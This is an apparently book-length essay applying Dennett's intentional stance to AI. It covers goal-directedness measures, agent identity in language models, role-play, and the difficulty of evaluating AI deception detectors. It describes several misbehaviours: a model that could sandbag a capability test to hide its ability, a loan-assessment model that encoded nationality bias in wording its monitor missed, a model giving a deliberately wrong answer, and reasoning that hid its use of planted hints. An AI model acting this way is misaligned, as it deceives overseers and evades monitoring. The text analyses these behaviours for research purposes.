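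A perfectly rational player would see that the bishop is lost and keep the pawns, losing three points in all. The program doesn't search far enough ahead to find that the bishop will still be captured after a pawn sacrifice, so it compares losing three points now with losing one, and gives up a pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and gives up the other pawn. Then it loses the bishop anyway, for a total of five points. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

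An opponent who assumes the program is perfectly rational won't predict either pawn sacrifice. She might explain the first by saying the program believed it would save its bishop. But she still wouldn't expect the second, since a rational player would have noticed that the first had failed. If she learns that the program looks only two moves ahead, she can predict the whole sequence by asking what a sensible player with that limit would do. She can also predict that a version looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, would foresee losing all five points and keep its pawns.

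The intentional stance can handle a systematic error once the predictor knows the limit that causes it. Stich is still right that the predictor can't discover this limit by assuming rationality. She has to learn it from the program's design or by watching the program lose. Dennett accepted something close to this, saying that rigorous predictions of lapses belong to the design or physical stance. In this case, however, the opponent needs the design stance only for the number two, and works out everything else from the program's goals and the information available to it.

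Stich prefers to do without ideal rationality. He thinks people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves, so they have difficulty with bizarre mistakes but not familiar ones. His account fits the lemonade stand example well, since most adults can remember being bad at sums. It is less helpful with machines, which may have limits that no human shares. A better way to predict a machine's behavior is to ask what a rational agent with its particular limits would do.

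Some flaws make a program inconsistent rather than simply limited. A faulty game-playing program might rate the same position as winning or losing depending on the order of the moves that led to it. Dennett's mild realism implies that there may then be no fact about whether the program believes it is winning or losing. Some language models raise the same problem when their answers change with the wording of a question. A predictor can still learn when each rating will appear, but she is then relying on the design stance.

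Stich also argues from Dennett's concession that we would have to think again about some "people" if they turned out to be organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. He asks why we would, since the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. He concludes that when we hold someone responsible, we mean more by "belief" than Dennett's definition provides.

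Dennett's account of control suggests a different answer. The discovery would not change the predictions, but it would show that the puppets lacked autonomy, because the Martians were making the puppets' choices. An observer can't tell this from the success of her predictions alone, and also has to find out who controls the puppets.

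## Measuring how well a goal explains a system

Dennett gave no way to calculate how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour. Since 2018 several groups of computer scientists, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have tried to supply one.

### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of explaining the same behaviour. They call a system a device when it is explained by how it responds to each input, and an agent when it is explained by what it is trying to achieve. The device description corresponds to Dennett's physical stance, and they leave out the design stance. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate which description predicts its behaviour better. For example, describing a neural network that plays Go as a device takes a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go"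 describes it as an agent in a few words.

The test system was a yellow triangle that could move up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, so there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of rules. The agent explanation assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. Each explanation gives a probability to the moves the triangle actually made, averaged over all possible sets of rules for the device, or over all possible goals and error rates for the agent.

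If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Here P(moves | agent) is the probability of those moves if the triangle is an agent.

In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent explanation gave its moves a probability of about 12 in a million, and the device explanation about 13 in a billion. Both probabilities are tiny because the triangle could have moved in many other ways. But the moves were over 900 times more likely for an agent than for a device, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. Even inefficient movement can indicate an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps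 to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because a device would hardly ever have reached the balloon.

The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, just as Dennett's Martians controlled their puppets, so the calculation doesn't show whose goal it was to reach the balloon.

The method only compares two explanations, so the winner may still be a poor one. When Orseau and colleagues had the triangle make a hundred random moves, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. But treating all four moves as equally likely at every step would have given that sequence about twenty times the probability that the device explanation did.

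The result also depends heavily on which goals the agent explanation allows. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the same moves gave odds of about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent.

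The choice of devices also matters. The triangle's devices were very simple, but the set could instead include every possible computer program. Some of those programs pursue goals, so every agent's behaviour would match that of some device. Describing an agent as a device would then take only a fixed number of extra bits, however long one watched it. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising programs that take a long time to run as one remedy.

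### Scoring a goal against a guess

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than a uniform guess does, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. This avoids having to choose a set of devices. To calculate it, one needs to know how often the system chooses each option in each situation. One also needs a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it would be for a system with that goal.

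The goal has to yield predictions that allow for mistakes. So the method imagines a noisy goal-seeker that usually picks better options but sometimes picks worse ones. For a single decision, it chooses an option with probability

P<sub>β</sub>(option) = e<sup>β × value of the option</sup> ÷ the sum of the same term over all the options

where β sets how reliably it picks the better option. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best option. Of all the policies that do equally well at reaching the goal, this is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about how the system works.

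The score for one decision is then

the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log<sub>2</sub> P<sub>β</sub>(choice) − log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ number of options)]

and the score for a longer task is the sum over its decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and can smell cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The β that best predicts the mouse makes the noisy goal-seeker choose the cheese 80 per cent of the time too. When the mouse goes for the cheese, this prediction beats a 50/50 guess by log<sub>2</sub>(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. When the mouse goes the other way, the prediction does 1.32 bits worse than the guess. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or 0.28 bits.

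| How often the mouse goes for the cheese | Score in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

These are also the savings per dot in Dennett's bar code frames, if one counts the mouse's wrong turns as dots of the wrong colour. The table is symmetric because a mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

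A system with more ways to act can score higher. One choice between two options can provide at most one bit of evidence for a goal. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps can provide up to 66 bits, if a single goal predicts every step. So the degrees of freedom that make an agent hard to control from outside also allow stronger evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of forty squares, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when the goal was three squares long. More policies do well when the goal is easier, so success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

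A program also searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior. When the agent was pursuing the three-square goal, the program found another goal that scored about 34, twice the score of the three-square goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behavior better. The best-predicting goal can therefore be narrower than the one a designer set.

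The score also depends on the form of the noise. When the agent made a random move a tenth of the time, its score for the goal its designers had set fell to 2.4, while the search found another goal that scored 26.1. This is probably because the noisy goal-seeker in the formula seldom makes serious mistakes, whereas a random move beside a cliff may well be serious.

### Goals made to measure

A search for the best-predicting goal needs some limit, because it is always possible to invent a goal that fits perfectly. A program that chooses between two drinks ten times can produce 1,024 different sequences of orders. Each sequence has a matching goal of the form "to place exactly these orders", so one of these goals will fit whatever the program does. Dennett's example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is uses a goal of this kind.

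Dennett's test for a real pattern deals with this by counting the length of the rule against the bits it saves. The goal tailored to the ten orders predicts all of them, which saves ten bits, but specifying it among the 1,024 possible goals takes ten bits, so the net saving is zero. The goal "to order whatever sold best last week" takes the same number of words to state for a thousand orders as for ten, so if it predicts well, it will eventually save many more bits than it takes to state.

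MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated goals in this way, but they instead consider only goals about outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and leave out goals about the actions themselves. They warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful, because its words are its actions. However, an investigator who doesn't think of the right outcome will get a misleadingly low score. If a shopkeeping program is trying to please its customers and she measures only profit, she may conclude that it has hardly any goal.

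Means and ends are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a program can affect its profit only through its sales and its costs. A theorem in the same paper implies that some goal about sales and costs will then score at least as high as any goal about profit.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this definition has conceptual and technical problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, including ones with many agents.

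The observer has to choose which outcomes, goals and kinds of noise to consider, and the examples above show how much those choices matter. But once she has made them, she can't choose the score. Similarly, Jones and Brown may bet on different patterns but can't decide how much money they win. If "objective" means that no observer has to choose anything, the paper is right. But Dennett never claimed that kind of objectivity for beliefs, and a measure can be useful without it, as long as people state their choices before they see the result.

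### Changing what the actions do

A system can also do the right thing by accident, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example against Orseau and colleagues, whose method relies only on what a system actually does and so could classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water. They add that the method is of little use for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be.

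If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right across some ice. Three times out of four it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it chooses left, 30 per cent.

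Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The two percentages swap. A mouse that wants cheese will choose left once it has learned about the ice, but a mouse that turns right out of habit will keep turning right. Before the change both mice always turned right, so any score based only on those choices would have been the same for both. Dennett's laboratory mouse, which adjusts when someone moves the food bar, behaves like the mouse that wants cheese.

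A further experiment can show whether the mouse's position matters to it as an end or only as a means. The experimenter controls whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

In general, the method starts from a list of variables and experiments that alter the rules connecting them. It identifies which rules respond to changes in the others, then produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are goals.

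This test excludes some machines that control things very well. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. A guided missile with its fins connected backwards would likewise steer itself further off course. Both machines use feedback to correct errors, but they can't adapt when their corrections start to have a different effect.

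The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a finished program trained by trial and error is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but that the training process is. Much of what looks like the machine's pursuit of a goal may therefore come from its makers.

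Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but their behavior can change in response to what they read. An experimenter could tell one copy of the office shopkeeper that customers no longer minded high prices, and tell another that customers had become more careful with money. If the model was pursuing profit, the two copies should set different prices.

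The causal test also depends on the investigator's choice of variables. If she leaves profit out of her diagram but includes sales, the test may label sales as the goal. The number of agents can also change with the diagram's level of detail. In one common training method, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, while a coarser diagram contains only one. The test also counts two agents as one if they share exactly the same goal, as when a robot is trying to give a person what they want.

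MacDermott and colleagues object that the investigator must also decide which variables represent rules the system could adapt to. An investigator can diagram the same mouse with or without such variables, and the method will find an agent only in the diagram that has them. They also prefer a graded score, which is closer to Dennett's view than a yes-or-no answer.

However, they accept that their own score may change when conditions change, and they suggest calculating it for behaviour under experimental changes. This seems the best way to use both ideas. An investigator could choose a goal based on a system's past behaviour, change the effects of the system's actions, and measure how well the goal predicts what the system does next. A goal contrived to fit the past behaviour would probably fail this test, because it describes only the choices the system has already made.

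### Skill and effort

A mouse with a blocked nose may want the cheese as much as any other mouse but find it only half the time. Its score on the two-option task is then zero, the same as that of a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. The noise in the formula doesn't distinguish the two mice, because it covers both mistakes and indifference.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by testing a model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from how well a goal predicts behaviour, so "effort score" is a clearer name for their measure:

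effort score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a separate test shows that a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on 80 per cent of the time. If it gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its effort score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. If it gets the cheese only 65 per cent of the time, its effort score is 0.5, because it beats chance by half as much as it could.

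Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of sixteen readings is off by about 0.2.

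The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 towers to estimate how well a model with that accuracy should do. On average, two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower of 15 centimetres, and the best two make one of 17.5. If a model's accuracy meant its towers should average 17 centimetres but they averaged 16.5, its effort score would be 0.75.

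In other tasks the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it also had to build them. At each step of building, there was a 20 per cent chance that a random action would replace its chosen action and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The hardest task combined measuring, planning and building. The researchers ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI thirty times on each task with each number of blocks.

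Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when told exactly what to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

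The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which is some evidence that the effort score measures a stable property of a model. This order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but did not close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

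The researchers tested whether conversation length alone explained the Gemini models' poorer results by leading them through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the office shop at a loss, had one of the two highest effort scores, so a high score for arranging blocks may be a poor guide to a model's work elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues call for tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. They ran their experiments in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often invented the simulated world's replies. The results may not hold for such models.

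A low effort score also has more than one explanation. The model may not have realised that better measurements would lead to a better tower, although the researchers read the transcripts and found that it nearly always had. It may also have been pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. The effort score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model with little drive can get the same score as one that is trying to keep its answers short.

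*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more general problem with judging a model by its behaviour. A capable model might behave well only because doing so serves some other goal, or might deliberately do badly in a test. The paper therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

A model could raise its effort score by deliberately doing badly in the separate test. Suppose the model whose towers averaged 16.5 centimetres had measured badly on purpose in that test, so that the researchers expected only 16.5 centimetres from it. Its score would rise from 0.75 to 1, and it would appear to be trying as hard as it could while hiding its ability.

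### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that AI models might already have, rather than giving them one. They had the models choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. They used a statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation around it. The further apart two averages are, compared with the variation, the more consistently the AI model should choose the outcome with the higher average.

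Suppose a language model prefers a free holiday to a free dinner 84 per cent of the time, and a free dinner to a free coffee 84 per cent of the time. If the variation is the same for all three, it should prefer the holiday to the coffee about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually prefers the coffee to the holiday, its preferences are circular and no utility function will fit them well.

The choices of larger models fitted a utility function better than those of smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models form more coherent values as they become more capable, and that adjusting only their outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

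This result matters for the intentional stance because an observer can't predict what a system will do from circular preferences. But it doesn't show where the preferences come from. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, notes that many people assume a language model's answers merely reflect biases in its training text. Finding a utility function that fits the answers doesn't rule this out. People's written opinions are fairly coherent, so a model that became better at imitating them would probably give more coherent answers too. The paper also cites work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations. This is better evidence that something inside the model shapes its choices.

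Dennett would care less about where a model's preferences came from than about whether they predict what it does. Choosing between described outcomes is only one kind of behaviour, and a model may act differently when it has tools and a job. The office shopkeeper, for instance, did not keep its promise to end the discount codes. To find out whether such a model prefers profit to pleasing its customers, an investigator would have to compare its answers to a questionnaire with the prices it charges in the shop.

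## Using the stance on language models

An investigator who compares a model's answers to a questionnaire with the prices it charges in a shop assumes that a single agent did both. Nobody would question this about a human shopkeeper, but one trained language model can run in thousands of conversations at the same time, and one conversation doesn't affect the others unless someone connects them. The model can also play a shopkeeper in one conversation and a pirate in another. The investigator therefore has to decide whether "it" is the trained model, one running conversation or the character before saying what "it" believes.

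### Which of these is the agent

The choice of what to treat as the agent affects predictions. Suppose a shopkeeping program promises a customer a refund, and the customer asks for the money in a new conversation. An observer who treats the trained model as the agent may expect it to remember the promise. An observer who treats each conversation as a separate agent will expect it to know nothing about the refund. The second observer will be right unless the program keeps notes that it can read in both conversations.

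The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours identifying the agent with the conversation. He describes the things people talk to as virtual entities "bound to conversation-based memory threads". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the alternatives that Chalmers rejects. The trained model is a poor candidate because it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The computer is a poor candidate too, because each machine handles many people's conversations and one conversation can move between machines. A running copy of the model, whichever machines it runs on, also has a problem, because a company can switch to a different model halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. The record of the conversation continues through the switch, because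 each step receives it from the step before. Chalmers calls this series of steps a thread.

Congdon doubts that threads are so unified. If two models took turns adding one token each (a word or part of a word), he expects the reply would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* disputes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's claim that users have no lasting conversation partner.

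These doubts matter less for prediction. The Earthling who predicted the dinner guest's arrival assumed he would remember the wine and still want to get home. She didn't need a theory of what made him the same person throughout the journey. Similarly, an observer can treat a thread as an agent to the extent that information and goals carry over from one step to the next.

When a model has tools, the agent may also be something larger than the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps its records. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once they had explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Whether the agent can cooperate therefore depends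 on whether "agent" means the model or the whole system. Anyone predicting what the office shop will do should consider the model's notes and tools, because a shopkeeper that lost its notes might order the same drinks twice.

Asking a language model what it is won't settle which entity an observer should be predicting. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) investigates whether changing what a model says about itself changes how it behaves. It uses five meanings of "I" in training, including the trained weights, a single running instance, and the whole family of the model's versions and successors. If developers can choose the model's answer in training, that answer is poor evidence for the observer.

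An observer can choose what to treat as the agent based on what she wants to know. A company deciding whether to release a model cares about what the model will do across all its conversations, while a customer cares about the next reply in his own conversation. The goal-directedness scores described earlier also depend on this choice, since someone has to decide whose actions to count.

### Playing a part

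The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that a chatbot plays a character. A language model continues text. If the text so far presents a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the model adds what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this account, "believes" and "wants" apply to the assistant much as they apply to a character in a play, without implying anything about the actor's inner life.

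One of their examples was the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it chooses an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A model doesn't have to choose an object, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. When the user gives up, the model names an object, but if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

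Suppose a language model is answering in a game of twenty questions with 64 possible objects, and each answer rules out half of those that remain. After five answers, two are left. An observer can predict that the model will name one of them, but there may be no fact about which one it is "thinking of". If the model writes private notes before replying, it could record a choice there, and that would create such a fact. In a later paper that discusses possible future agents with bodies, Shanahan considers agents that role-play "a whole distribution of characters" at once.

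*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further, using Dennett's account of real patterns to argue that the characters themselves plausibly have minds. The paper starts from two people playing Dungeons & Dragons. It holds that a chatbot's character emerges from the conversation between user and model. It rejects the views that the user is only keeping up a pretence with himself and that the model simulates a character with no mind.

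The pattern in a character's behaviour can be real in Dennett's sense. Someone predicting what a chatbot pirate will say about the navy does better by thinking about pirates than by thinking about language models. But an actor playing Hamlet will leave the stage if the fire alarm goes off, which an observer couldn't predict from Hamlet's character. A chatbot pirate may likewise stop talking like a pirate when the user mentions chest pains. To predict this, an observer has to look beyond the character to what the developers trained the model to do in any role.

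Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity", such as a model that only continues text, because we normally use the word for people and animals that act. He explains that he was commenting on when the word is appropriate, and that readers had wrongly taken an earlier paper of his to be reductionist. A system that is built on a language model and acts, as the office shopkeeper did, is a little closer to the normal cases than a model that only completes sentences.

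Chalmers avoids the argument over the word "belief" by introducing the term "quasi-belief". In the passages that Congdon quotes, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, and quasi-desires are defined in the same way. Dennett's test for belief is much the same, but Chalmers does not claim that a system that passes it really believes anything. This makes his position similar to Dennett's in 1971, before *True Believers*. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some.

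Congdon complains that quasi-beliefs are also fragile, because a user can reverse them by telling the model to play a villain. But that instruction changes the character, so we should expect the beliefs to change too, and anyone who knows about the instruction can also predict what the villain will do. His complaint is stronger against conclusions about the model as a whole, because a belief that only one character has is a poor guide to what the model will do when it plays another. Some preferences persist across characters, such as the Claude models' concern for animal welfare, but Congdon thinks these are still rather sparse.

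### Belief, desire and action

The practical difficulties are clearest where people most want to know what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind ask how to test a detector of deliberate deception by AI models. For such a test, researchers need examples of behaviour they know to be deceptive and examples they know to be honest. But a false statement counts as deliberate deception only if the model believes something else and is trying to mislead someone.

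Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's predictive test for belief, which programmers already apply informally. A programmer might say that Gemini, Google's model, is confused because it thinks she is using the software tool virtualenv when she is using another, poetry. She then corrects the prompt and expects better code.

The intentional stance connects beliefs, desires and actions, and Smith and colleagues point out that someone who knows two of these can often infer the third. If a dog wants food and believes an unattended sandwich is on the table, it will probably go to the table. If the dog wants food but walks past the table, it probably hasn't noticed the sandwich.

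The second inference works because people know what dogs want. Feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating are reasonable guesses at most animals' goals, so an observer can work backwards from an animal's actions to its beliefs. Nobody has such a list for language models. Training rewards them for reducing their errors, but Smith and colleagues compare calling this the models' goal to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Evolution favours animals that spread their genes, but the animals don't think about doing so. An observer who sees only what a model does can't work out both its beliefs and its goals, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out what the numbers are.

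Animals' beliefs are also more stable. A dog that knows where its bowl is doesn't forget when a different person walks in, whereas a few sentences at the start of a conversation can change what a language model seems to believe about its situation, its user or itself. The model may also treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

A further problem with conversation is that the model only talks, so an observer can't compare its words with its actions. If a man says he has no money and then buys a car, the purchase is evidence against what he said. When a chatbot says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, an observer has only the two statements to judge by. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying models that use tools. For example, the office shopkeeper's continued discounts were better evidence of what it would do than its promise to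 end them.

Even good evidence leaves some vagueness about what a person or a model believes. A man who arrives at work without his keycard may say that he left it at home. He might believe that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which of these he believes. We don't need to know this to predict that he'll borrow a spare card.

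### A liar, an actor or a mistake

A test of honesty called MASK shows how easily role-play can look like lying. In one scenario, the model is given the role of a secret agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. This counts as dishonest under MASK because the reply contradicts information in the model's instructions.

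But the model also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, as a person writing a story might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was in a bunker with the President. They asked several Google models whether MASK's instructions resembled ones they would receive in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of them unconvincing, and much less plausible than a set of instructions written by real users. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote MASK's instructions, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

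These answers don't prove that the model recognized the scenario as artificial at the time. Asking whether something is realistic invites suspicion, and the model might not have considered the question otherwise. Smith and colleagues found better evidence by telling models they could stop role-playing and asking them about themselves. After a MASK scenario, the models nearly always stopped playing the character.

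The result was different when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, and dropped the claim only when given strong evidence or contrived prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a detector that flagged its answer as a lie would be wrong.

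| What Gemini might be doing | What it believes | What it wants | Its answer when told to stop role-playing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing a part | It is Gemini | To go along with the game | Gemini |
| Lying | It is Gemini | To mislead the user | Qwen |
| Making a mistake | It is Qwen | To tell the truth | Qwen |

As the table shows, asking the model to stop role-playing can provide evidence against play-acting, but a determined liar would give the same answer as a mistaken model. The model might also just be obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject that explanation because the effect disappeared when they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. This is weak evidence by itself, since a merely obedient model could take "stop role-playing" to cancel an instruction to pretend but not one that never mentioned pretending. They also noticed that implausible identities, such as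 political figures, didn't persist in the same way. Obedience doesn't explain why plausibility would matter, but belief might, since people also find plausible claims easier to believe.

A model's own explanation sometimes helps in interpreting its behavior. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter, which appears to be deception for a good reason, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plans. Smith and colleagues think it probably wanted both to refuse and to follow the single-letter instruction, and gave the wrong letter as a compromise. They allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to keep from explaining itself.

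Choosing which belief to check can be difficult too. In a MASK scenario about a church with a rodent infestation, a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admitted to a minor pest problem but invented reassurances that it was nowhere near the sanctuary and that a pest control firm was dealing with it. MASK marked the reply as honest because it checked only whether the model denied that the staff knew. A second AI model, which judged the whole exchange, labelled the reply deceptive.

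### Habits and strategies

A model that misleads someone with a false statement may not have been trying to. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives birds just by looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would play differently if she thought he could see her cards. The most serious worries about AI concern deception like the poker player's, such as when a model deliberately does badly on a test because it expects this to get it released.

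The difficult cases lie between the opossum and the poker player. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may understand that it has fooled its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining exactly as before, it has probably learned a habit.

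They apply this to a model that other researchers at the company had trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another copy read the summary and made the decision. The invented data rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise and the second copy could still act on.

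An observer could say the model wanted to favour some nationalities, believed the monitor would object, and hid what it was doing. But the model would have behaved the same way if training had only given it a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could show this.

An experimenter could tell the model that no monitor will read the summaries. If it was using critical language to hide its reasons, it should be more likely to mention nationality openly. If it was acting out of habit, the summaries should stay the same. She would have to check that the model believed her, because a strategic model that doubted her would also leave its summaries unchanged.

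Tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs have the same problem. In a standard story, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A model that says he will look in the blue cupboard seems to know what Maxi believes. But van Duijn and colleagues report experiments with similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and models sometimes still answered as if it were false. The familiar form of the story seems to have triggered those answers.

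Researchers can sometimes read a model's motive in the reasoning it writes before it answers. If that reasoning includes an intention to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues think there is generally little doubt about how to label what the model does next. Reasoning that mentions no such intention is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answers to questions. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. Future models might also learn not to write down plans to mislead.

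Researchers can try to avoid these problems by giving a model a known belief, training it on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues found this less helpful than they had expected. The training doesn't always work, particularly if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to find out whether the model believes it. Beliefs that affect more than what the model says are easier to check. For example, other researchers trained a model to believe that its user was a man or a woman but not to reveal this, and the belief still affected how the model behaved towards the user.

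### How much the evidence supports

In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that training a language model to predict the next word doesn't settle what the model needs in order to do so. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, just as it helps animals survive and reproduce. They therefore disagreed with some philosophers who think that looking for a model's beliefs is pointless because it is only trained to predict words. They considered it largely an empirical question whether a particular model tracks truth. They also tested two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity, but both failed in basic ways when the sentences changed.

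A small model that plays the board game Othello gives their view some support. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, researchers trained it only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and never showed it a board or told it the rules. The researchers could still work out where the pieces were from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So training on prediction alone can produce an internal record of a situation, which the model can use to predict what comes next. Such a record is some of what people mean by a belief, though this one covers only the squares on a board.

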